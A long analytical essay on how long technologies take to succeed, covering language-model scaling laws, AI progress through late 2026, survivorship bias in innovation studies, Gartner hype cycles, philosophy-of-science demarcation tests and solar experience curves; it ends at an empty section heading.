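Language models grew out of the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1948 he showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from what came before, and he devised the measure researchers still use to judge such predictions. Around 1990 IBM trained a statistical translation system on the records of the Canadian parliament, and the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used a small neural network to predict the next word. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network that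 most large language models now use. It processes all the words of a passage at once, so it suits parallel chips.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, found that a transformer's errors fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, its training text and the computing power behind it. The curve held over more than seven powers of ten. Such a regularity is called a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the form most people now cite in 2022:

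L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. L is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. A lower loss means better prediction. The 1.69 stands for the part of language that no model could predict.

DeepMind's own model had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, which gives:

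L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as much computing power. Its loss would be:

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

The hundredfold increase halves the avoidable part of the loss. In terms of probability, the model's typical confidence in the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. (Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, later found that DeepMind had fitted the constants badly and put the floor at about 1.82, but they kept the form of the equation.)

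Companies could use this trend to plan, because they could estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. However, nobody could calculate from the formula what a model with a loss of 1.81 would be able to do. A rise from 14% to 16% could have meant slightly smoother prose or the ability to write a working program, and researchers had to train and test the model to find out. The formula also assumes that the training method stays the same and that there is always more text of the same quality. Like the duty of a steam engine, the loss reliably measured one kind of improvement, but people had to look elsewhere for evidence about other uses.

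### The alchemy dispute of 2017

Rahimi called machine learning alchemy five years after the ImageNet result, when the networks were clearly working. He was accepting an award for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. He granted that alchemy had worked up to a point, since alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, dyes and glass. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs, but engineers were now building systems for health care and public debate, and he wanted those to rest on knowledge that people had checked.

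His evidence was how fragile the methods were. He read out an email from an engineer whose network's error rate had jumped from below 25% to nearly 100% after someone changed how the software rounded numbers, and nobody could say why. He asked researchers for simple experiments and theorems that would explain such things.

LeCun replied the next day that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He called the accusation dangerous. He said the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would succeed, despite ample evidence that the networks worked.

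LeCun had the better historical case, and Vapnik's bet is an example of the attitude he had in mind. But he did not answer the complaint about fragility. A network can work well on average and still fail badly for reasons nobody understands, which matters more in a hospital than in a photo album. Rahimi was not claiming that the goal was out of reach, so the dispute had little bearing on whether neural networks were making real progress. Unlike alchemists trying to make gold, neural network researchers in 2017 could measure in a few days whether a change had reduced the error.

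Others have compared AI with alchemy more kindly. Mitchell quotes Terry Winograd, who built a well-known language program around 1970. In 1977 Winograd compared AI with medieval alchemy because researchers were "pouring together different combinations of substances and seeing what happens". He expected some good to come of it, as chemistry had come from the alchemists' experience. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, also called the field "a kind of alchemy" in 2017. Mitchell concludes that researchers need a scientific theory of intelligence to understand what true progress in AI is.

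Such a theory would be useful, but the advances since 2021 came without one. Mitchell was describing real faults. Networks at the time often learned shortcuts, meaning patterns that gave the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason, and they failed when the situation changed. Mitchell also thought that calling OpenAI's GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence repeated the first-step fallacy. Mitchell was right about inferences drawn from GPT-3 alone, but the same approach, with far more computing power and further training by trial and error, has since produced much more capable systems.

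### Late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had run several independent checkers and certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

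Alpöge supplied one of the opening ideas and then, by his own account, Claude "far outpaced" him. AI had already helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. In October an OpenAI model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see even that in his lifetime.

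The result is strong evidence partly because people had named it as a test in advance, so nobody can dismiss it as an easy problem picked out afterwards. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. The result also fulfills, very late, Simon's promise that a computer would prove an important new theorem. The successful approach was the one Simon had not pursued, although the checkers that certified the proof apply explicit rules of logic, much as the theorem provers of the 1950s did.

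METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI systems, tracks a broader trend. It gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, most of them in software, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Most of the figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
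|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public model | By November 2026 | 27 hours (on new, harder tasks) |

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the old rate and tenfold at the new one. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

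### Work that a computer cannot check

A program can check whether a Lean proof is valid, and can also mark the answers to most of METR's tasks. This suits reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train models. A model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the method works best when a computer can recognise success quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But when they had leading models carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

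METR found something similar when it added tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same article, Kapoor welcomes the new tests and is not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

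Figures from inside the AI companies also show shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing some kinds of code to 79% for monitoring training runs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

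Naam is right that 27 hours shouldn't be read as the length of an ordinary job that a model can take over. But OpenAI's figures are also rising fast. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on the shorter tasks and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Models are improving at both kinds of work, but much faster where a computer can check the answer, and it isn't clear whether the other kind will catch up.

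Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, would object to using time horizons to measure progress. He has argued for decades, most fully in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), that designers should build tools that extend what people can do and leave them in control, rather than try to replace them. He compares machines modelled on people to early flying machines with flapping wings. On this view, a time horizon measures progress in the wrong direction because it tracks how much a model does alone. A better measure would be how much more people achieve with AI than without it.

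METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by about as much as the earlier trend would have produced in two, mostly because of AI. People still directed the work and used models as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that employees with access to the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The measured gain was much smaller, perhaps because faster individual work soon runs into other delays.

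Gains in the wider economy may take longer still. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of change in society to depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how fast models improve. Steam had a similar delay. Crafts estimates that it added little to British growth before 1830, although Watt's engines had been saving coal since the 1770s.

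## How long successful technologies took, and what the samples leave out

Steam engines, aeroplanes and neural networks are well known because they worked, and a few such cases aren't enough to establish how long a technology normally takes. Several groups of researchers have measured development times for larger collections of technologies. Their typical figures range from 7 years to more than 50, mostly because they chose different start and end points. All of these collections consist of successes, so they are of little use for estimating the chances of a project that has not succeeded yet.

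### Five collections and their clocks

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how soon new low-carbon technologies could reduce emissions. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, they measured the time 13 technologies took to get from the first laboratory test of a prototype to 20% of their peak number in use. Only four generate electricity, and the rest include cars, cash machines and televisions.

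Marketing researchers have mostly timed products that people buy. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied the sales take-off, when years of low sales give way to rapid growth, for 30 products launched in the United States over about 150 years. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, measured only the gap between the last patent before launch and the first substantial sales for 32 consumer durables. Golder, Shacham and Mitra (2009), in *Innovations' Origins*, traced 29 radical innovations back to their initial concepts.

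In *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, Bento and Wilson (2016) timed the early period in which a technology becomes established in the market. The table uses their summary of Agarwal and Bayus's results.

| Collection | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, 13 technologies | First laboratory prototype | 20% of peak number in use | Median 32 years, range 20 to 69 |
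| Agarwal and Bayus, 30 products | Invention | First sale | Average 30 years |
| The same 30 products | First sale | Sales take-off | Average 14 years |
| Kohli and colleagues, 32 products | Last patent before launch | First substantial sales | Median 7 years, range 0 to 23 |
| Golder and colleagues, 29 innovations | Initial concept | Mass market | Average at least 50 years |
| Bento and Wilson, 16 energy technologies | Early experiments | Established in the market | Average 22 years |

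How long the mobile phone took depends on the start and end points chosen. Gross and colleagues and Kohli and colleagues both date its invention to 1970 and its launch in the United States to 1983. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) dates the end of its period of low sales to 1985. By 1999, Americans owned 20% of the eventual peak number of phones. The mobile phone therefore took 13 years to go from invention to launch, and it reached 20% of its peak about 16 years after launch, or about 29 years after invention.

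Averages also obscure how widely the waits varied. Bayus and colleagues list the years of low sales for 30 American product markets. If each product took off the year after that period ended, the average wait was 14 years and the median was 10. Compact disc players took off after two years, while electric blankets went on sale in 1915 and didn't take off until 1952.

In the sample of Kohli and colleagues, the products that started slowly were not especially important ones. The blender took 14 years to reach substantial sales, the refrigerator 8 and the clothes washer 4. Products that took longer to reach substantial sales also tended to take longer to go from there to peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect). The dishwasher took 23 years to reach substantial sales and another 49 to reach its peak.

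### What the clocks leave out

Most of these studies start timing a technology only after someone has made it work, at least in a laboratory. The rule that Gross and colleagues use would start timing the aeroplane around 1900 and leave out the century after Cayley's first papers. It would never start timing gold-making by furnace, because nobody made that work. Fusion is hard to place because it is debatable whether any machine so far is a prototype of a power station. Most of the studies therefore leave out the years before a first working prototype, the years that defenders and critics of a late technology argue about.

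Golder and colleagues do include that period, which is probably one reason their average is the longest. But it is easy to choose a different starting date for a concept. Gross and colleagues start solar power in 1954, when Bell Laboratories developed a silicon cell, and get 55 years to widespread use in Germany. Scientists had established in the late 1870s that light can produce electricity in selenium. Counting from then would stretch the 55 years to about 130, just as starting with Hero's toy would stretch the history of steam power.

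The end of the measured period can also move. In the study by Gross and colleagues, the car took 69 years, longer than any other technology, although Americans took to cars quickly in the early twentieth century. The threshold was 20% of the highest number on record. American households had a record 258 million vehicles in 2014, so the threshold was about 52 million, which they reached in 1954, when they had 53 million. An analyst applying the same rule in 1954 would have set the threshold at a fifth of 53 million, or 10.6 million, which Americans had passed years before. The car seems slow partly because the market kept growing for another sixty years.

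Researchers also disagree about when the car was launched. Gross and colleagues use 1908, when Ford began producing the Model T. Bayus and colleagues date the first car sales to 1890 and treat 1908 as the last year of low sales.

Some delays had nothing to do with whether the technology worked. Combined-cycle plants, which are efficient gas-fired power stations, took 46 years to reach widespread use in Britain, from 1949 to 1995. European rules restricted the use of gas to generate electricity for 15 of those years, so the full 46 years shouldn't be counted as the time needed to develop a difficult technology. Manufacturers had sold the first large plants in Japan and France in 1970, and once the rules changed, the plants took only five more years to reach widespread use in Britain.

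None of these measures of development time starts from the date an invention first became possible, which can be long before or after people began working on it. People tried to fly for centuries, but no engine was light enough until the 1890s, so measured from that date flight was hardly late. An invention could also be easy to build for a century before anyone tries. A delay most needs explaining when every part has been available for decades and able people have tried to build the machine, but it still doesn't work.

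Development time also varied by type of product. In the study by Gross and colleagues, technologies for generating electricity took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for everything else. Consumer products took a median of 27 years if they replaced an existing product and 35.5 if they needed a new market. The flat-screen LCD television took 20 years and the older cathode-ray television took 44, presumably because broadcasters and viewers already existed when the LCD arrived. Bento and Wilson also found shorter early phases for technologies that could directly replace an older one. The groups compared by Gross and colleagues are small, and their study warns against firm conclusions.

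### Whether development is getting faster

Newer products appear to have taken less time in two of these studies. Gross and colleagues noticed this in their 13 technologies, but wanted a larger sample before calling it a trend. In the list by Bayus and colleagues, the seven products launched in 1970 or later took off after about 6 years on average, compared with about 16 years for the 23 earlier ones. This seems to support the reader who told Brooks that the cycles are getting shorter.

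But at least part of the difference comes from how researchers choose such samples, which include only products that have already taken off. A product that went on sale in 1980 and took as long as the electric blanket would have taken off in 2017, fifteen years after Agarwal and Bayus published their study. They could only have included the fast products of that generation. The slow ones had not yet taken off, and nobody could have told them apart from failures.

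Gross and colleagues include one case of this kind, the LED light. They give it a duration of 24 years, from its invention in 1992 to 2016, but they also report that LEDs were only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not reached widespread use. The 24 years is therefore a minimum, although they count it as a complete duration in their median.

Kohli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between a product's launch year and its wait before substantial sales. Their sample left out slow recent products, which should have made the later waits look shorter, so the absence of any trend is fairly good evidence that this particular wait had not shrunk by the early 1980s. This evidence doesn't apply to software or to the years since.

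### A hundred slow successes

Survivorship bias means drawing lessons from successes alone because nobody recorded or counted the failures. Suppose a historian looks for technologies that succeeded after more than forty years and finds 100. The table gives three hypothetical histories that fit this finding equally well.

| Slow successes | Slow failures | Share of slow projects that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
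| 100 | 25 | 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 900 | 10% |

The historian has the same list of 100 successes in each case. Adding another 50 would make the list more impressive but would not show which row is true. To find that out, the historian has to count the failures.

Even the top row would not make slowness a good sign, because a delay by itself never raises the odds of success.

The researchers left failures out deliberately. Gross and colleagues wanted technologies with good data that policymakers would recognise. Kohli and colleagues say that data on failures are harder to find, and that managers assume their own product will succeed ("why else would they launch it?"). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, all 30 of Agarwal and Bayus's innovations created successful new markets. It is also hard to tell when a technology has failed. Alchemists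 at the Académie were still trying to make gold fifty years after its secretary began publicly ridiculing the idea, and an observer in 1995 could have classed neural networks as either a success or a failure.

These choices are reasonable for the questions the researchers asked. Gross and colleagues argue that governments should not rely on future breakthroughs to deal with climate change, because even a successful one would probably take decades to spread. A sample of successes can support that argument, but not the claim that a struggling energy technology will eventually succeed.

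The bias can also affect the signs of success that people look for. Agarwal and Bayus found that in every market they studied, the number of competing firms rose before sales surged. But firms may rush just as eagerly into markets that then collapse, and the sample includes no such markets, so an investor can't infer from it that a rush of new firms means sales are about to take off.

A list of successful technologies can leave out many failures by the companies that sold them. Golder and colleagues found that 76% of the firms that were first to sell an innovation in their sample failed to launch it in the broader market. Someone who picked the right technology and backed the first company to sell it would usually have backed the wrong company.

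Even a sample made up only of successes can be used to estimate how often a technology that will eventually succeed is still unfinished at a given age, which an observer needs to know to apply Bayes' rule. In the study by Gross and colleagues, 4 of the 13 technologies took more than forty years: cathode-ray television, gas-fired power stations, solar power and the car. Suppose an observer gives a technology a 50% chance of success, then learns that it is still not in widespread use forty years after its laboratory prototype. A technology that will never succeed would certainly be unfinished, so the likelihood ratio is 4/13, or 0.31, and the probability of success falls to about 24%.

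This drop is larger than the one in the invented example near the beginning, where the ratio was 0.7. It is probably too large, because the sample leaves out recent technologies that are still developing, and 13 cases are very few. The starting odds also have to come from another source. Bento and Wilson say their results cannot be used to assess a technology in advance, because some of their measurements can be made only after its life cycle is complete.

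### Technologies chosen before anyone knew the outcome

A better sample would list technologies while people were still excited about them and then follow every one. The research firm Gartner has unintentionally produced something close to this by publishing charts since 1995 that place new technologies on a "hype cycle". In this model, a technology emerges, reaches a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly to practical use. People in Silicon Valley often cite the cycle to argue that disappointment with a technology is only a stage on the way to success.

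Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed the charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), part of which Machine Learning Times reprinted. Of the technologies on the 1995 chart, object-oriented programming became commonplace, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition, which seemed almost ready, took decades longer. More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts by 2016, but only "a handful" had followed the cycle from start to finish, according to the passage that Virgin Media Business quotes.

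The Economist extended this work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and widespread adoption. Of those that reach the despondency stage, six in ten do not recover. Many others, such as cloud computing and social media, became widely used without a bust.

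If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, about half of the set must have fallen into the trough, because the fifth that completed the cycle were 40% of those that fell (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5). So about 30% of the set fell and did not recover.

| Path | Share of all technologies |
|---|---|
| Fell into the trough and recovered | 20% |
| Fell into the trough and did not recover | 30% |
| Never fell into the trough | 50% |

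These figures are enough to reject the idea that a technology in the trough will normally recover, but they don't show whether falling into it is a bad sign. That depends on what share of the technologies in the bottom row became widely used. If more than 40% did, a technology in the trough has worse prospects than one that has avoided it.

The counts are also rough. The Economist doesn't say how many technologies it followed or what it counted as recovery, and it quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania calling the data "vibe-based". The two analyses also disagree, both on the totals (a fifth of 200 would be 40, more than a handful) and on particular cases. Mullany counts cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that completed the cycle. The Economist says cloud computing never had a bust, and gives the 3D printer in every home as an example of a hope that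 never came back.

Gartner's choice of technologies causes further problems. Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, points out that some technologies vanish from later charts, and that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already on its way up, without having passed through the peak. A technology also has to attract attention to get onto a chart, so the charts leave out obscure failures too, though probably fewer than a list of successes does.

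"Did not rise again" can also mean "has not risen yet". The Economist observed that AI had gone through hype and despair for decades without reaching the final stage of the cycle, and that only 5.1% of American companies were using it to produce goods and services. Two years later, it seems that AI was close to recovering at the time. Some of the other technologies in the trough may recover as well, so six in ten is probably a little too high.

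The charts go back only 31 years. They give some evidence of how often a fashionable technology survives its first disappointment, but they don't follow any project for forty years or more, so we still have no count of how many projects that long have failed.

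## Proposed signs of real progress, compared across the cases

Nobody has counted how often forty-year-old projects succeed, so an observer must judge each one on its own record. Defenders and critics of late technologies usually appeal to one of six signs of real progress: useful products at every stage, sustained improvement in a quantity the goal requires, obstacles that researchers have broken into specific problems, continuity between the easy and hard parts of the task, weakening of the main constraint on progress, and no known law of nature that rules out the goal. There is a good argument for each sign, but each is misleading in at least one of the six cases.

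### Six signs and their awkward cases

Customers lose money if a machine doesn't work, so regular sales are hard to fake. Their money also pays for the next improvement, as mine owners' money did for steam engines. But sales only show that a product works for its buyers, who may not care about the inventor's goal. Alchemists had mineral acids, phosphorus and eventually porcelain to sell, while the Wright brothers had nothing useful to sell until 1905.

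Growth in a quantity that the goal requires is a better sign of progress. A fusion power station can't run on a plasma that loses its heat too quickly, so a rising triple product reduces a real obstacle. But this sign can also mislead, as it did with Cyc. The rule count rose for decades, and Lenat's staff wrote far more rules than he had thought necessary, but the program never began to teach itself because something else held the project back.

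Papert thought a field had matured when its researchers worked on specific technical problems. This helps because people can solve such problems separately. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, suggests that technologies that divide easily into parts may improve faster, since engineers can test a part without testing the whole system. However, George Starkey's notebooks were full of specific problems, and Cyc's engineers solved more than a thousand of them. Language models, by contrast, succeeded without anyone first solving grammar, word meaning and common sense separately.

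Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy is the reason to ask for continuity. If the method that handled the easy cases also handles slightly harder ones, and then harder ones still, that is some reason to expect it to go further. But people can often see the continuity only after someone has done the hard part. In 1995 few people could see a path from reading handwritten digits to holding a conversation. Steam power's path was discontinuous, because Trevithick had to give up the condenser, Watt's greatest improvement, to make an engine light enough to move itself.

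A weakening constraint can explain both why a project has failed so far and why it might soon succeed. Often the constraint weakens because of work outside the field. Issues in Science and Technology's *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* distinguishes between new products that come from advances in science and those that become feasible because existing technologies, such as integrated circuits, have improved. Neural networks are an example of the second kind, since they benefited from chips made for video games. But Papert blamed small computers for the limits of symbolic AI, and computers millions of times more powerful did not give its programs common sense.

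Magee's first requirement for an invention is that it obey natural law. This is enough to reject a perpetual motion machine without testing it. It would not have helped anyone reject gold-making in 1600, when the best theory of metals supported it. An observer can also misapply a correct law, as Newcomb did when he argued that a large flying machine could not lift its own weight.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

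Philosophers of science have faced a similar difficulty with theories, because even the best ones conflict with some observations. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly as the Earth goes round the sun. Astronomers couldn't detect this shift for almost three centuries, because they had no telescope good enough to measure it until 1838, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. Their failures to detect it were about equally likely whether the theory was right or wrong, as with failed attempts to fly before there were light engines.

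Imre Lakatos, from whom Dreyfus took the term "degenerating research programme", concluded that one should judge a series of theories instead of a single one. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) describes a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a protective belt of other assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the belt, which can be good science or a bad excuse. If a planet strays from its expected path, for example, a follower of Newton keeps the law of gravity and looks for an unseen planet nearby.

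Lakatos calls a programme progressive if each new version predicts facts that neither its predecessor nor any rival predicted, and some of these predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley watched a comet for a short stretch of its path and used Newton's theory to calculate when it would return. It came back on time, after both men had died. A programme is degenerating if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions keep failing and its defenders explain each failure afterwards. Tiffereau, for example, blamed France's weak sunlight when he failed to make gold there.

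Lakatos said that young programmes "may take decades before they get off the ground". He also thought that a degenerating programme could recover, and that it was not dishonest to keep working on one. This amounts to the weak claim, that slowness does not show failure. But he set no deadline, and critics complained that his rule would never give anyone a reason to stop.

Larry Laudan, another philosopher, offered a partial answer in 1977 by distinguishing accepting a theory from pursuing it. A researcher may reasonably pursue an idea that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. This distinction helps the researcher more than the funder, who has to choose among many such ideas.

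Paul Thagard wanted a test that also considered how researchers behave. In 1978 Thagard, in *Why Astrology is a Pseudoscience*, proposed that a theory is pseudoscientific if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It has been less progressive than its rivals over a long period and faces many unsolved problems.
- Its practitioners make little attempt to solve those problems, do not care how it compares with its rivals, and are selective about the evidence.

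Ten years later Thagard proposed a looser list of typical features, such as a lack of simplicity and unity, according to *Paul Thagard’s Demarcation Criteria*.

Under Thagard's 1978 criterion, a theory can be scientific at one time and pseudoscientific at another. Gold-making was not pseudoscience in 1600, because no rival theory of metals had done better. Fifty years later, Starkey would have easily met the second condition, since he recorded his failures and tried to correct them. But he was still attempting something impossible with a furnace. The criterion can identify people who have stopped testing their ideas, but not careful people who spend their lives on an impossible goal.

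### Tests for theories and tests for machines

Neither philosopher was writing about technology, and parts of their tests fit it badly. A machine can work even if the theory behind it is false. The Cornish engineers had a wrong theory of heat while their engines were rapidly improving. Alchemists discovered new facts about nature that did not bring them any closer to making gold.

The demand for risky predictions applies better to these cases. The Wright brothers made one about their weather vane, and Cortes and colleagues made several about the errors of neural networks, all of which came true. Nuckolls's first forecast for laser fusion was just as bold but badly wrong. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has also made a risky prediction by publishing what SPARC should achieve.

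Lakatos and Thagard both compare a theory with its rivals. This comparison matters even more for technology, because a working machine can become obsolete when a rival improves, as the airship did, while a true theory stays true. Fusion power stations will have to compete with the price of electricity when they open, and solar panels have been getting cheaper for fifty years.

### The experience curve and solar cells

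In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer unrelated to the Kitty Hawk experiments, found that the cost of aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time manufacturers doubled the total number they had ever built. The relationship is now called the experience curve:

cost = initial cost × (cumulative output)^−b

Cumulative output here means everything produced so far, as a multiple of the starting amount. The exponent b determines how fast the cost falls. Each time cumulative output doubles, the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^−b, called the learning rate.

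ITRPV (2026), a yearly review by the solar industry, gives a learning rate of 26% for the price of solar panels from 1976 to 2025. Each doubling therefore leaves 74% of the price, so 2^−b = 0.74 and b = 0.434. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, manufacturers had produced 0.3 megawatts of panels by 1976, at about $106 per watt. By the end of 2025 they had shipped 3,178 gigawatts, or about 10.6 million times as much. The formula gives:

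106 × 10,600,000^−0.434 = $0.09 per watt

The actual price was also $0.09. This is less impressive than it looks, because the analysts calculated the 26% from the same fifty years of prices, and the two prices may be in dollars of different years. But a rule with one exponent still describes a fall of more than 99.9% quite well. (Our World in Data calculates a learning rate of 19.3% for 1976 to 2019, but this is a slip, and its own figures give 24%.)

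Forecasts are harder because the learning rate depends on the starting year. It is 40.8% if the analysts start in 2006 instead of 1976. At the 2025 rate of shipments, the next doubling would take about four and a half years. The price would then be 6.7 cents per watt by the trend from 1976 and 5.3 cents by the trend from 2006.

The trend is also unreliable over short periods. Cumulative shipments rose by 29% in 2025, which should have lowered the price by about 10%, but the price rose by about 9% after years of panel overproduction. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to reforms in China that stopped factories from expanding.

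A price trend doesn't show that a material may run short, so an observer would have to learn of that risk another way. PV Tech reports that the solar panels shipped in 2025 used 21.4% of the world's silver supply. In one scenario in the ITRPV review, the industry installs 4.5 terawatts a year by 2050, more than six times the 2025 shipments. At today's amount of silver per watt, that would take about 136% of the present supply. Manufacturers are already using less silver and starting to replace it with copper, so the limited supply may not stop them.

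### Whether output or time drives the trend

People disagree about why the experience curve works. Our World in Data argues that greater output lowers prices because engineers learn as they produce more. Its main evidence is a study of American weapons in the Second World War, when demand came from the war and not from falling prices. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), the same study found that growing experience and a trend unrelated to output each contributed about half of the fall in cost.

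The two explanations are hard to separate because output usually grows at a steady percentage rate. If cumulative output grows as e^(gt), where t is time and g is the growth rate, the experience curve becomes:

cost = initial cost × e^(−bgt)

This is the same formula as the one for a steady yearly fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts based on output and forecasts based on time against past data, and found that those based on output were only slightly better. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction.

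An experience curve has no measured starting point for a technology that nobody sells yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how the cost of fusion components such as magnets and lasers might fall as factories make more of them. The calculation needs a first-unit cost and a learning rate, and both are guesses for a whole fusion power station. Even at solar's learning rate of 26%, builders would need about 200 times their initial output to cut the cost to a tenth. If the first station were ten times too expensive, somebody would have to pay for many unprofitable stations before new ones became competitive.

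### Improvement before anything is sold

Technologies can improve a great deal before they have customers. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while nobody was producing them commercially. The improvements came from research rather than factory experience, through new materials, changes in how researchers made the devices, and smaller features. Fusion and flight before 1903 are therefore not unusual in having made progress without sales.

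The 13 technologies have since had mixed commercial success. Quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit very pure colours, reached televisions in 2013, mostly to improve the colour of an ordinary backlight. Resistive memory, which stores data by changing a material's electrical resistance, came into use in some small controller chips but did not replace flash memory. Transistors made of organic materials are still rare in products. In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a working processor from more than 14,000 carbon-nanotube transistors, but chipmakers continued to use silicon.

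Rapid improvement in the laboratory did not guarantee a large market. Funk and Magee's sample can't show how much it helps, because they chose technologies that had improved and did not compare them with ones that had not.

Magee had earlier collected more than 40 long trends, with improvement rates from about 1% to 45% a year. The faster the improvement, the sooner an observer can recognise the trend. Gordon Moore, who predicted the growth of computer chips in 1965, could see a tenfold improvement in three and a half years. Magee estimates that an engineer working on batteries or turbines would have needed a career of about 40 years to see as much. Whether four decades of slow improvement is a sign of trouble may therefore depend on what is normal for the field.

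Early data also give little indication of where a trend will end. Magee fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, to the figures Moore had in 1965. The fitted ceiling was below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 chips had about a billion. Extrapolating without a ceiling would have been accurate for chips but not for the triple product of tokamaks after 1995.

Magee and Chris Benson, a former MIT graduate student, later tried to estimate improvement rates from patents. Their 2015 method, described in MIT News' *Patents forecast technological change*, uses how recent a technology's patents are and how often later patents cite them within three years. The number of patents hardly matters, since three-dimensional printing had 300 to 500 patents and improved as fast as semiconductors, which had about 150,000. The method's estimates closely matched the measured rates of 28 technologies.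 The researchers then forecast the next ten years for 11 emerging technologies and expected nuclear fusion to be among the slower ones.

Whether they were right depends on the measure. Tokamaks did not beat their triple product record in those ten years, but the energy output of laser fusion rose steeply. Slow improvement also doesn't mean that a technology is unimportant. Batteries were among the slower improvers in the 2015 study, and Our World in Data lists them among the technologies that started in small niches and spread everywhere.

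Singh and colleagues extended the patent approach to 1,757 fields that cover 97% of American patents. Their estimates of the rate of improvement range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for one kind of network software. At 1.9% a year, performance takes about 37 years to double. Researchers had direct measurements for only about 30 fields, so nobody has checked most of the estimates. The rates also don't show whether a technology will ever be good enough for a particular purpose.

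### The signs at dates before the outcome

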